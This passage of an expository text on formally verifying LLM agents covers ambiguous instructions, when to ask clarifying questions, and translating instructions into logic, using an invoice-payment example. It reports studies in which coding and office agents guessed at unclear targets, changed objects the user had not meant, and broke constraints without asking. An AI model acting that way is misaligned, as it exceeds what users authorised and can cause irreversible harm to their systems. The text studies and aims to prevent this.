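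*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) makes this choice explicit. For a given sentence, its user declares one finite list of edits that keep the meaning and another of edits that change it, such as negations, swapped names and altered quantities. Let R_inv be the largest distance in embedding space from the sentence to anything on the first list, and R_sig the smallest distance to anything on the second. If

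R_sig² − R_inv² > 0,

then every harmless edit on the lists lies closer to the sentence than every harmful one. The check is exact arithmetic and covers nothing outside the lists. For the note on the Harlow invoice, somebody would have to write down the ways of giving and withholding approval, and the certificate would be as good as that person's imagination.

Other recent work relies on different assumptions. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) certifies robustness to changes in meaning for models that match images with text, but it assumes that cosine similarity measures how strongly a meaning is present. The filter that kept nearly every word-level edit is a reason to test that assumption before relying on it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* fits a statistical distribution to the embeddings of harmful text and uses it to derive guarantees for classifiers that screen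 for harmful prompts.

Network size also limits verification. *NLP Verification* estimates that the best verifiers handle networks with tens of millions of parameters, while BERT, a small language model by current standards, has about 110 million. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes formalizing robustness over discrete text as an open problem, though it expects verifying individual properties to become feasible for models with billions of parameters. For now, Casadio and colleagues suggest placing a small verified classifier in front of a large model. The firm could use one to catch notes that look conditional and send them to a person. The proof would cover the classifier but not the embedding that feeds it.

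### The fields of the Harlow record in order of difficulty

*Payee* is the easiest field to ground. The bank's convention determines which account a number refers to, a checksum catches a misread digit, and the supplier register holds an independent copy of the number.

*Amount* comes next. Nobody disputes what "4,200 pounds" means. A program can confirm that the separate charges on the invoice add up to it, but the parser can still pick the wrong total from the page.

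*Due* is slightly harder. "30 November 2026" refers to one day, but 03/11/2026 is 3 November in London and 11 March in New York. Some invoices give no date and ask for payment within thirty days of receipt. The due date then depends on when the invoice arrived, which can't be determined from its text.

*Approved* is by far the hardest to ground. Its value depends on who wrote the note, whether that person had the authority, and what they meant, which they may only have implied. No checksum can verify it, and a robustness proof would need a list of the wordings that give approval, which comes close to requiring a definition of correct reading, and nobody has one. The firm can avoid most of this by having managers approve invoices with a button in its accounting software, so that *approved* becomes a database entry like the supplier's account. This works because approval is the firm's own act,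 but the firm can't control how Harlow words a discount, a reminder or an amendment to the contract.

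## What instructions leave ambiguous, unspecified or implied

With an approval button, the agent would not have to interpret notes, but it would still receive its instructions in natural language. "Pay the Harlow invoice if everything looks right" can fail to determine what the agent should do for several reasons, and a parser that handles one of them well may miss another.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and silence

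A phrase is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning in the language. Lexical ambiguity comes from a single word. "Head office has sanctioned Harlow" could mean that head office has approved the supplier or penalised it.

Scope ambiguity arises when a sentence doesn't show how words such as "a", "every" and "not" combine. "A director must approve every invoice" may require one director to approve them all, or allow a different director for each. If there are two invoices and two directors, Patel and Osei, each approve one, the firm has met only the looser requirement.

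Reference ambiguity occurs when a word could refer to more than one thing. In "The Marsh invoice arrived with the Harlow invoice, and it's approved", "it" could mean either invoice.

A vague word, unlike an ambiguous one, can have a single meaning and still leave borderline cases. "Pay small invoices without asking me" is vague because nobody can say at what sum an invoice stops being small. Anyone who writes the instruction as a formula has to choose a limit, perhaps 500 pounds, that the user never set.

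An instruction is underspecified when it leaves out something the agent must decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a speaker who has sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto and plans to visit "one of my sisters". The phrase is clear, but the listener doesn't know where the speaker is going. Similarly, "Pay the Harlow invoice" doesn't specify whether to pay today or on 30 November, or which of the firm's accounts to use.

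People overlook most of the ambiguity in their own sentences. "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds" can mean that the same person has an accident every 10 seconds, but people rarely notice that reading. A user who types an ambiguous instruction therefore often doesn't know that it needs fixing.

### What a reply implies

Implicature is what a speaker conveys without stating it. Suppose the agent asks the warehouse manager whether it can pay Harlow for two batches of parts, and she answers, "The first batch was fine." She hasn't mentioned the second batch, but a human clerk would infer that something was wrong with it and hold the payment.

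*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) explains the clerk's inference. People in a conversation normally assume that everyone is following a cooperative principle, which is to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires. Grice divides it into maxims of quantity (give enough information and no more), quality (don't say what you believe false or lack evidence for), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear). If the manager knew that both batches were fine, her answer would give too little information. To keep assuming that she is cooperative, the clerk must suppose that something is wrong with the second batch or that she hasn't checked it.

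To work this out, the clerk needs to know the conventional meaning of the manager's words, what they refer to, the maxims, the context, and some background knowledge. The clerk must also assume that the manager shares all of this. The agent receives only the words and whatever context someone has given it.

Grice's account also shows why implicature is hard to formalize. A speaker can cancel an implicature, in this case by adding "and so was the second". In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so the implicature can't be a logical consequence of the original sentence. An implicature may also be indeterminate. Here, more than one explanation would make the manager's answer cooperative, and the list of such explanations can be open-ended.

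Grice wrote mostly about exchanging information but said that his scheme should also cover directing other people's actions. In one of his examples, someone mending a car needs four screws and expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. A user who says "Pay the Harlow invoice" likewise expects the agent to pay that invoice and do nothing else to Harlow's account, and wouldn't think to say so.

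### Three formulas for one instruction

Suppose the user types, "Pay Harlow's invoices up to 4,000 pounds." Three invoices are open, for 2,500, 3,000 and 4,800 pounds. The firm has approved all three, and each is within the contract limit. Let m(i) be the amount of invoice i and y(i) the amount the agent pays on it, with y(i) ≤ m(i). The 4,000-pound limit could apply to three things.

| What the 4,000 pounds limits | Formula | Most the agent may pay |
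|---|---|---|
| the size of an invoice it may pay | ∀i (y(i) > 0 → m(i) ≤ 4,000) | 5,500 pounds |
| the total of its payments | Σᵢ y(i) ≤ 4,000 | 4,000 pounds |
| its payment on any one invoice | ∀i (y(i) ≤ 4,000) | 9,500 pounds |

The symbol ∀i means "for every invoice i", and Σᵢ means the sum over all invoices. If the limit applies to the size of an invoice, the agent may pay the two smaller ones in full but must not pay any of the largest. If it applies to each payment, the agent may also pay 4,000 pounds towards the largest. A verifier can check payments against any of these formulas but can't determine which one the user meant.

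Some actions are safe under every reading. Paying only the 3,000-pound invoice satisfies all three formulas, and a program can find such actions from a list of readings. But if the user wanted both smaller invoices paid, Harlow would still be waiting for 2,500 pounds, and an action chosen this way may violate a reading that nobody listed.

### Why rereading does not help

Engineers can often reduce sensor noise by averaging repeated measurements. If a thermometer makes independent random errors with standard deviation σ, the average of n measurements has standard deviation σ/√n, so a hundred measurements cut the typical error to a tenth. Rereading an instruction, however, produces the same characters every time. Running the parser on it a hundred times may produce a hundred identical formulas, but that agreement could result from a consistent bias in the parser.

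The user's purpose and the setting would settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "I ordered filet mignon" doesn't specify whether the meat should arrive cooked. A customer would complain about raw meat in a restaurant but not at a butcher's. Similarly, "up to 4,000 pounds" probably limits the total if the firm is short of cash this week, and each invoice if the user likes to look over large ones herself.

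Collecting more data doesn't always resolve uncertainty in sensing. More photographs from the same spot won't reveal a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry. More data can also help with an ambiguous instruction, because records of past payments may reveal what the user usually means. The remaining difference from sensing is that the user may never have decided what should happen with three open invoices, whereas the pedestrian is either there or not.

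### How well models cope

Language models did poorly in early tests of ambiguity. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, collected 1,645 examples, labelled by linguists, in which ambiguity affects whether one sentence follows from another. When GPT-4, then a leading model, was asked to spell out the possible meanings, human judges accepted its answers 32% of the time, compared with 90% for those in the dataset.

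Models have since improved at implicature, at least on some tests. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that some leading models approach human performance on selected benchmarks, while smaller ones often take words literally. Such tests supply the context needed to work out the answer, whereas an agent carrying out a task may have to find that context or realise that it is missing.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly, using seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions. One version was complete, and the others made the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or left them out. In a sales-report task, for example, the complete version named the authoritative source of data, while the ambiguous one referred only to available sources. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ran every version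 three times in each of four harnesses (the programs that manage a model's context and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

| What was wrong with the instruction | Task completed | Constraints obeyed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
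| constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Completion rates for unclear goals are low partly because nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly asked and waited was counted as failing to finish. The zero in the last row also needs careful interpretation, because Huang and colleagues scored agents against rules the agents had never seen. Still, agents completed as many tasks when the constraints were left out of the instructions as when they were included, so a missing rule can't be detected from whether the task was finished. The row for ambiguous constraints is a fairer test of how well agents interpret instructions, and it shows that they broke a constraint in more than half of the runs.

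Success on complete instructions didn't predict success on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates when the instructions were complete, but came fourth and fifth out of five on average across the incomplete versions.

The risk is clearest when an instruction doesn't identify its object. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 69 families of software-operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of code, and varied the wording to get 2,208 prompts. The environment and the correct action stayed the same within each family. They tested five combinations of model and harness with human confirmation switched off. When the prompt named its target exactly, agents took the correct action and did nothing else in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When the prompt used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the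 old one", that figure fell to 8.6%, and agents changed something the user hadn't meant in 75.1% of the runs in which they acted. In the logs, agents picked a plausible object from what they could see and went ahead.

The models were fairly small or older, and the prompts were deliberately bad, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents make mistakes in ordinary use. But they suggest what an accounts agent might do when told to "pay the old one" if Harlow has two invoices outstanding.

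### When a question is worth its cost

An agent that isn't sure which invoice the user means can ask, and whether it should is a decision like any other. Let p be the probability that its preferred reading is right, L the loss if it acts on a wrong one, and c the cost of a question, including the user's time. Suppose for now that the answer is always correct. Acting at once has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, while asking costs c, so the agent should ask when

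(1 − p)L > c.

With p = 0.95, L = 10,000 pounds and c = 5 pounds, the expected loss from acting is 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 pounds. This is more than c, so the agent should ask even though it is very probably right. If only 50 pounds were at stake, the expected loss would be 2.50 pounds, which is less than c, and the agent should act.

This is a special case of the value of information, a standard idea in decision theory that *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies to language-model agents. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and calculates the expected value of its best action. For each possible answer to a question, it updates those probabilities, then calculates how much better its best action would be on average. It asks the question when this improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. Suppose there are two readings, and the right payment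 has a value of 0 and the wrong one −L. A fully informative answer then raises the expected value from −(1 − p)L to 0, which gives the rule above.

Dong and colleagues object to the common alternative, which is to ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold. An agent told to ask when it is less than 90% sure would treat the 10,000-pound payment like the 50-pound one and ask about neither. They compared the methods with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a game where naming an animal earned 1 point, diagnosing a disease earned 10 and each question deducted 0.01, their method scored 14.14 and the best threshold scored 11.49.

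The rule also identifies questions that aren't worth asking. As *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes, a question has no informational value if its answer wouldn't change what the agent believes, what it may do, or how good its options are. If the agent can't tell which of two identical copies of an invoice the user means, L is zero even though p is only one half.

The cost c is hard to estimate, and a flat 5 pounds is a simplification. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention, so a question about one takes time the person could have spent helping with another. But the agent can do other work while it waits for an answer.

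### When the probability or the answer is wrong

The agent has to supply p itself, and it may be miscalibrated, meaning its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. If it reports 0.9999 when its true rate is 0.95, it computes an expected loss of 1 pound when the real expected loss is 500 pounds. Because 1 is less than 5, it pays without asking.

With these stakes, the agent should go ahead only if p is above 1 − c/L = 0.9995. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 2,000, the firm would need about 6,000 independent test readings without a mistake, and few firms have that many labelled instructions. Future instructions would also have to resemble the tested ones.

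Underconfidence costs less than overconfidence. An agent that reports 50% confidence when it is right 95% of the time will ask about the 50-pound payment, spending 5 pounds to avoid an expected loss of 2.50 pounds. For the large payment, asking would have been right even if the agent had reported its confidence accurately.

The answer can also be wrong. Let q be the probability that it is right. An agent that asks and follows the answer has an expected loss of c + (1 − q)L, so asking is worthwhile only when

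(q − p)L > c.

If q is 0.99 and p is 0.95, the left side is 400 pounds and the agent should still ask. If q is 0.90, asking and then following the answer would raise the expected loss from 500 pounds to 1,005. A careful agent would instead weigh the answer against its own evidence. At these values, its own reading would remain more probable even if the user contradicted it, so the answer couldn't change its action and asking would waste 5 pounds.

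*CAPTURE* (2026) analyses asking in a similar way, with a fixed penalty for asking and a chance that the answer is false. Its proof requires the answer to be equally reliable whichever option is true, which may not hold for people. An employee who doesn't know whether the second batch arrived may find it easier to answer "yes, pay it" than to go and look. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were no doubt fine, but someone who approves everything out of habit gives the agent no information.

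The user can settle whether the 4,000 pounds limits the total, even if she hadn't considered it before. If she doesn't know whether Harlow delivered the goods, the agent should ask the warehouse.

### Whether agents ask when they should

Agents differ widely in how often they ask users questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models through 100 sessions each on underspecified office tasks, with a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, the share of runs that ended in a question ranged from 1.7% for DeepSeek-V4 to 44.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. The harness also mattered. One OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's harness but in 10.5% in another.

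How often agents ask doesn't show whether they ask at the right time. Their behavior hardly changed with the stakes, which is more telling. Ji and colleagues wrote half of their prompts so that the action affected a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it. Agents acted in 64.0% of those runs and in 65.5% of the low-stakes ones. They asked more often when the target was unclear, presumably because they could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant. When only the user's intention became vaguer, they asked more often at first, then less often at the vaguest level.

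Other studies also find that models ask too few questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one benchmark in which all ten models asked too little, and did so increasingly as the conversation went on, and another in which agents tended to invent missing details of a tool call. Telling models to ask doesn't reliably fix this. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. Without such a prompt, models often settled on one interpretation and answered confidently and wrongly. This suggests that p is too high when it matters, though the study didn't measure p directly.

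Agents could handle incomplete requests much better if they asked good questions. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, built 516 tasks in simulated shopping, music and other everyday apps, each with a gap that only the user could fill. In one illustration, the user asks to return "the shirt I bought last week" after buying several. Another language model played the user and revealed facts from a fixed list if the agent asked for them. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8%, which rose to 78.1% when the researchers gave it the user's facts in advance. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in getting the information from the user.

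Asking questions helps much less when the user forgot to mention a rule than when the goal is missing. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answering agents' questions by taking each run in which an agent asked something and substituting the same system's average result on the complete instruction. The estimated success rate rose by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 when the constraints were missing. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that one question recovers everything the instruction left out. An agent that doesn't know a rule exists will put p close to 1 and see nothing to ask about.

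The firm can take part of this decision away from the model. The rule is equivalent to asking whenever L exceeds c/(1 − p). If tests show that the parser reads 95% of instructions correctly, and a question costs 5 pounds, the threshold is 100 pounds. The firm could treat the whole payment as the possible loss and have the verifier block any payment above 100 pounds until the user confirms it. The amount in a payment order is already formal, so the block wouldn't depend on the model's confidence. Ji and colleagues similarly recommend mandatory confirmation for broad or irreversible actions. But most invoices are for more than 100 pounds, so the user would have to confirm nearly all of them. And if the prompt read only "Pay Harlow 4,200 pounds?", she could truthfully answer yes and still assume that someone had checked the hours Harlow billed for.

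## Translating an instruction into a typed specification

A verifier can enforce the check on Harlow's hours only if the specification includes it. Writing specifications by hand takes time and training in logic, so researchers have tried using language models. Usually, a developer first declares the variables and their types. A language model then drafts a formula over those variables, and an ordinary program checks the draft's syntax and types. A verifier tests each of the agent's actions against the accepted formula before the action takes effect.

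*Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, VeriSafe Agent, for agents that operate phone apps by tapping and typing. Earlier safeguards had a second language model review the agent's actions. Reviewing an action beforehand requires predicting its effect, which models often get wrong, and reviewing it afterwards is too late to stop a payment. VeriSafe Agent uses language models to translate the instruction once, at the start, and then uses rules to check the agent's actions.

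### Declaring variables and writing rules

The app's developer declares a set of states, each with a name, a description and typed variables. A restaurant app might have a state *RestaurantInfo* with a variable *name*. Each variable has one of six types: string, number, Boolean (yes or no), enumeration (one item from a fixed list), date or time. The developer also attaches code to the app's buttons. Before a tap takes effect, this code computes how the tap would change the variables. Lee and colleagues estimate that each state needs five to ten lines of code.

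A specification is a list of rules of the form

p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₙ → o,

where ∧ means "and". Logicians call this a Horn clause. VeriSafe Agent treats the predicates on the left as conditions that must all hold before the agent does o.

Lee and colleagues use the example of a user who wants a table at restaurant R before 7 PM and tells the agent to do nothing if none is available then. Their first rule allows a reservation if the restaurant is R, the date is today, the time is before 19:00 and a table is available. Their second ends the task once the reservation has succeeded. Their third ends it without a reservation if the same restaurant, date and time conditions hold but no table is available. Any condition on a variable that the agent hasn't yet observed counts as false, so the agent can't make a reservation while required information is missing.

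The third rule has a flaw that is easy to miss because the rule is correctly typed and, in English, sounds much like the instruction. If the agent tries 18:00 and finds it full, all the rule's conditions hold and the task counts as complete, even if a table is free at 18:30. The user probably wanted the agent to give up only if every time before seven was full.

### Drafting, checking and enforcing

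VeriSafe Agent's intent encoder is a language model that drafts the rules from the instruction and the declared states. A program checks that the draft follows the grammar and that each value has the type of its variable. For example, it rejects *name* ≥ 100 because *name* is a string, and returns an error message so the model can try again. A second model then turns the rules back into prose, and a third compares that prose with the instruction. This comparison can catch mistakes in meaning, but unlike the type check, it depends on a model's judgement.

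The encoder sometimes hallucinated when there were many declared states. Lee and colleagues therefore store specifications that have worked and suggest predicates from them for later instructions.

While the agent runs, the verifier updates the variables and rechecks the affected predicates. A false predicate normally produces only a warning, because the agent may be partway to a correct result. For example, an agent told to buy three apples will have one, then two, before it has three. If the agent repeats the action after a warning, the verifier allows it. The verifier blocks critical actions, however, until every condition in the rule holds.

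However, the agent decides which actions to label critical. If it fails to label a payment, the verifier can only warn it. The accounts firm avoids this weakness by sending every payment through the verifier, and an app developer could avoid it by marking the payment button as critical in advance.

### The Harlow instruction as a formula

Suppose the firm's developer declares these variables for the accounts agent:

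| State | Variables and types |
|---|---|
| Invoice | supplier (string), net (number), gross (number), due (date), approved (Boolean) |
| Payment | registered (Boolean): whether the payee is the account in the supplier register |

Harlow's invoice has a net amount of 3,500 pounds for the work and a gross amount of 4,200 pounds, which includes 700 pounds of value-added tax.

"Pay the Harlow invoice if everything looks right" doesn't name any tests, so the model also needs the firm's three. From these it drafts:

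Invoice(supplier = "Harlow", approved = true, gross ≤ 5,000) ∧ Payment(registered = true) → Pay.

If the model had written *gross* ≤ 30 November 2026, the type check would have caught the error, because a date can't be a limit on a number. But if it had written *net* ≤ 5,000 when the contract limits the total including tax, the formula would have passed, because *net* and *gross* are both numbers. It would also have given the right answer for this invoice, since 3,500 and 4,200 are both below the limit. The mistake would matter only when Harlow billed, for example, 4,500 pounds plus 900 in tax, and the agent paid 5,400. By then, a system that stores successful specifications might be suggesting *net* because it worked last time.

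Finer types would catch more errors. VeriSafe Agent has no type for money, so it can't distinguish pounds from euros, or an amount from an invoice number declared as a number. If a developer also gave amounts before and after tax different types, the program would reject any comparison between a net amount and a gross limit. But someone would still have to read the contract to find out whether the 5,000-pound limit is net or gross.

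The mistake here is in the rule φ, so it can occur even when the parser has read the invoice correctly.

### What VeriSafe Agent's accuracy measures

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 300 instructions for 18 phone apps, using GPT-4o as the language model. They paired each of 150 instructions with a sequence of actions that carried it out correctly. For the other 150, they kept the actions but changed a detail of the instruction, for example from "top-selling books" to "newly released books", so the verifier should reject the actions.

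VeriSafe Agent judged 94.3% of the cases correctly when it translated each instruction from scratch, and 98.33% when it also had a stored list of suitable predicates. With the list, it raised four false alarms and missed one error. On 25 harder tasks, the agent failed 15 when working alone. Feedback from the rules corrected 9 of these failures, or 13 with stored predicates, while feedback from model reviewers corrected none.

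These are good results for checking by rule, but they don't show that missed errors are as rare in practice. One miss in 150 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and the altered details were easier to spot than a confusion between net and gross. The researchers didn't have the commercial apps' source code, so they marked up the screens by hand with the predicates and the changes each action would cause. The test therefore measured how well the system translates and checks when people have already supplied a suitable vocabulary.

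Text comparison is another weakness. VeriSafe Agent treats two strings as equal if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, so that "Jan 01" matches "January 1st". This is convenient for dates, but it could also accept one supplier in place of another with a similar name. For a payee, the firm should compare account numbers exactly.

### Reading "always" and "until" aloud

VeriSafe Agent controls the order of events by making the goal of one rule a condition of the next. Many other translators use linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". G means "always", F "eventually", X "in the next step" and U "until". These operators connect simple statements called atomic propositions, such as "the invoice is paid", which play the same role as predicates in the firm's rule.

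Here is a rule for invoices in LTL, with ¬ for "not":

G(received → (¬paid U approved)).

In English, the formula reads "Always, if the invoice has been received, it is not paid until it is approved." The formula is slightly stronger than the English because the ordinary "until" in LTL also requires the second event to happen eventually. If the manager permanently rejects the invoice, the firm violates the formula even if it never pays. A variant called weak until, written W, drops that requirement. English uses "until" for both, and the firm almost certainly means the weak one.

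### From templates to editable translations

One way to avoid such mistakes is to limit the formulas a translator can produce. *NL2LTL* (Fuggitti and Chakraborti, 2023) presents a package with a set of standard LTL patterns, to which users can add their own. The package's page, IBM's *From Natural Language to Linear-time Temporal Logic*, gives the example "Eventually send me a Slack after receiving a Gmail", which fits a pattern where one event must eventually follow another. Experts can check each pattern once, but the program can still choose the wrong pattern for an instruction. An instruction that fits none of the patterns needs a new one.

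*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) accepts free-form sentences and shows the user how the model translated each part. In one example, a requirement forbids two grants, g0 and g1, from holding together until this is allowed, and the tool pairs the phrase "do not hold at the same time" with ¬(g0 ∧ g1). A user who spots a wrong pair can edit it, and the model then redrafts the whole formula. This is easier than correcting a long formula directly, but the user still has to recognise that a pair is wrong.

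The first drafts often needed such editing. Five experts wrote 36 sentences they expected to be difficult, and the tool translated 44.4% of them correctly before any human help. Cosler and colleagues counted a translation as correct only if it matched the meaning the expert had intended, even when the sentence allowed another. The models were from 2022, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

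Some ambiguities in wording don't affect the result. Cosler and colleagues give the example "a holds until b holds or always a holds", which could mean (a U b) ∨ G a or a U (b ∨ G a), where ∨ means "or". These formulas are equivalent because both are true exactly when a holds up to the moment b does, or forever. A program can confirm this by converting both formulas into automata, simple machines that accept or reject sequences of events, and checking that they accept the same sequences.

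### What the 2026 translators achieve

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) puts an intermediate language between English and LTL, with one fixed phrase for each operator, such as "always" for G and "eventually" for F. A neural network translates the requirement into these phrases, and a conventional parser turns them into LTL. A separate program then rejects any formula that nothing could satisfy or that everything satisfies, since neither kind can be a useful requirement.

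Quansah and Bonnah trained and tested the system on 218,871 requirements from thirteen domains, including aerospace and finance. It produced well-formed formulas for 93.7% of the test requirements, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula. Of the wrong outputs, 71.6% passed all the checks. Quansah and Bonnah state that passing the checks does not show that a formula captures what its author meant.

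In a sample of these undetected errors, 41% had the wrong scope, such as (p U q) → r in place of p U (q → r), and another 28% confused operators such as U and W. The paper's network has only 3 billion parameters, and the general-purpose models compared with it date from 2024 (the best scored 15.4%), so current models may do much better. Both kinds of error still deserve attention because type checks can't detect them. Every LTL formula is true or false at a given moment, so moving a bracket produces another well-typed formula.

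*NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between translations to find errors. Two language models each translate a sentence into a formula at two levels of randomness, which gives four candidates. The system converts these into automata and finds sequences of events that some candidates allow and others forbid. A language model then judges whether each sequence fits the original sentence, and the two translating models revise their formulas until they largely agree. If all four candidates start with the same mistake, the system finds no disagreement and accepts the wrong formula.

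Before testing NeuroSTAR, Saha and colleagues examined four existing test collections and removed up to 48.43% of the entries. In one collection, 76 of the 100 test items also appeared in the training data. Another 18 items across the collections had wrong or trivial formulas, or changed their meaning when applied to finite sequences of events. The remaining 60, less than half of the removals, were ambiguous about timing. For example, "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there" could either forbid or allow a visit to B before A. Saha and colleagues think that a writer who says "first" means to forbid it, but the collections' answers consistently allowed it.

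They removed the sentences with ambiguous timing to produce what they call the strict sets. They also reworded seven sentences in the robot-task set where a word such as "there" could refer to two places. The table compares NeuroSTAR with the average result of the same models when prompted once with five examples.

| Test set | Models asked once | NeuroSTAR |
|---|---|---|
| robot tasks, ambiguous timing included | 86.2% | 87.8% |
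| robot tasks, strict | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| synthetic sentences, ambiguous timing included | 76.5% | 75.8% |
| synthetic sentences, strict | 97.4% | 100.0% |

Current models are therefore very good at this kind of translation when the sentences are clear. Much of the improvement came from removing unclear sentences, though, and no one removes the unclear parts of a user's instruction before the model receives it. In *ConformalNL2LTL*, Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025) refer uncertain cases to a second model and then, if necessary, to the user. They report that this achieves a success rate the user chooses in advance.

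The robot tasks are also short, averaging nine words. Saha and colleagues compared them with sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words. The four candidates had the same meaning for 86.7% of the robot tasks but only 25.0% of the law sections.

### A law translated too loosely

When an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren and lights on, Virginia law requires drivers to pull over as quickly as traffic permits, stop, and stay there until the vehicle has passed, unless an officer directs otherwise. NeuroSTAR's formula includes the exception for the officer and correctly uses the weak form of "until". But it translates "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit" as "eventually", so a driver who ignores an ambulance and stops at the roadside ten minutes later satisfies the formula.

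Saha and colleagues had no correct formulas for these laws, so they used a limited test. For each formula, they generated one short sequence of events that violated it and asked people whether the sequence also broke the law. The answer was yes for 89 of the 106 formulas they reviewed, which is encouraging but doesn't show that all 89 translations were correct. The test can expose a formula that forbids something lawful, but a formula that forbids too little can pass. In the ambulance case, a driver who never stops breaks both the law and the formula, so that sequence wouldn't reveal the missing urgency.

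### Who chooses the predicates

Saha and colleagues found that the main limit on formalizing the driving laws was missing vocabulary. They had no ready-made list of atomic propositions, so they asked a language model to write one from the text of the laws, and it produced 352. Even so, many distinctions had no proposition to express them. One law describes several forms of aggressive driving, such as speeding and following too closely. NeuroSTAR reduced it to

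G(¬ego_aggressive_driving),

or "always, our car is not driving aggressively". As a piece of logic this is faultless, but the whole content of the law is now inside one proposition, and the formula doesn't determine when that proposition is true. The list also had no propositions for many distances, speeds and named roads, so NeuroSTAR often dropped those details.

A translator can't easily repair such a gap. The prompt in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) forbids the model to use propositions outside a given list or to add assumptions about the domain. This prevents invented variables, but if the list lacks something the sentence requires, the model has to leave it out or use the nearest substitute. The firm's developer declared no variable for whether Harlow did the work, so no draft of the payment rule can require it, however clearly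 the user asks.

*NL2TL* (Chen, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) trained a translator on sentences with the atomic propositions hidden, so that it would learn patterns such as "if … then eventually …" and apply them in new domains. This suits the logical structure, but something else must then connect each domain's words to its propositions. Quansah and Bonnah supply a written definition of each proposition as an input. Without these definitions, the share of correct formulas fell from 27.8% to 19.3%.

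How much each predicate covers also matters. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (2023) gives one robot mission in two forms. With predicates such as "the robot delivers a bottle of water to location A", the formula needs 4 predicates and 10 operators, compared with 16 predicates and 46 operators when it is written over the underlying states of the system. People will find the short version easier to review, but they have to trust whatever decides that a delivery has happened. Lee and colleagues warn developers that coarse predicates leave loopholes and very fine ones cause false alarms. They recommend starting with fine ones, because a missed error is usually worse than a false alarm.

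Someone must also decide when each predicate holds. In VeriSafe Agent, developers do this in code. If the code sets *approved* to true when a manager presses a button, the predicate has a clear meaning. If it searches the filed invoice for the word "Approved", Harlow's billing stamp will count as the firm's approval, however well the instruction is translated. Lee and colleagues considered having language models define the states automatically, but kept developers in that role because a model's mistakes in these definitions would undermine every later check.

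### A valid proof about the wrong model

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds the same gap between form and meaning in automated planning. Planners often use a formal language called PDDL, in which each action has preconditions and effects. In one benchmark the survey cites, GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL for 96.1% of the problems, but only 24.8% of its descriptions were correct. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. The survey concludes that verifying a planning model with the wrong preconditions or effects gives false assurance.

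They rate the evidence for seven of their nine main claims as very uncertain, and newer models may well have improved on these percentages. Their conclusion about false assurance doesn't depend on the numbers. Suppose a language model writes a PDDL description of the firm's payments and leaves out the effect of each payment on the bank balance. The firm has 20,000 pounds, and the agent plans to pay five invoices of 4,200 pounds each. A verifier can correctly prove that the balance in the PDDL description never falls below zero, but the payments will overdraw the firm's real account by 1,000 pounds.

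## Checking automatically that a formula matches the sentence

Checks of syntax and types catch neither the missing bank balance nor the confusion of *net* with *gross*. No program can settle by calculation alone whether a formula matches an English sentence, but programs can compare formulas with each other. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver looks for values that make a set of formulas true, or proves that there are none. If we use it to look for an invoice on which only one of *gross* ≤ 5,000 and *net* ≤ 5,000 is true, it might return one for 4,500 pounds net and 5,400 gross. If no such invoice were possible, the two formulas would be equivalent.

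Researchers have built several kinds of check on this ability. All of them still need a language model to read the original sentence, so their reliability depends heavily on what the model has to decide.

### Three translations that must agree

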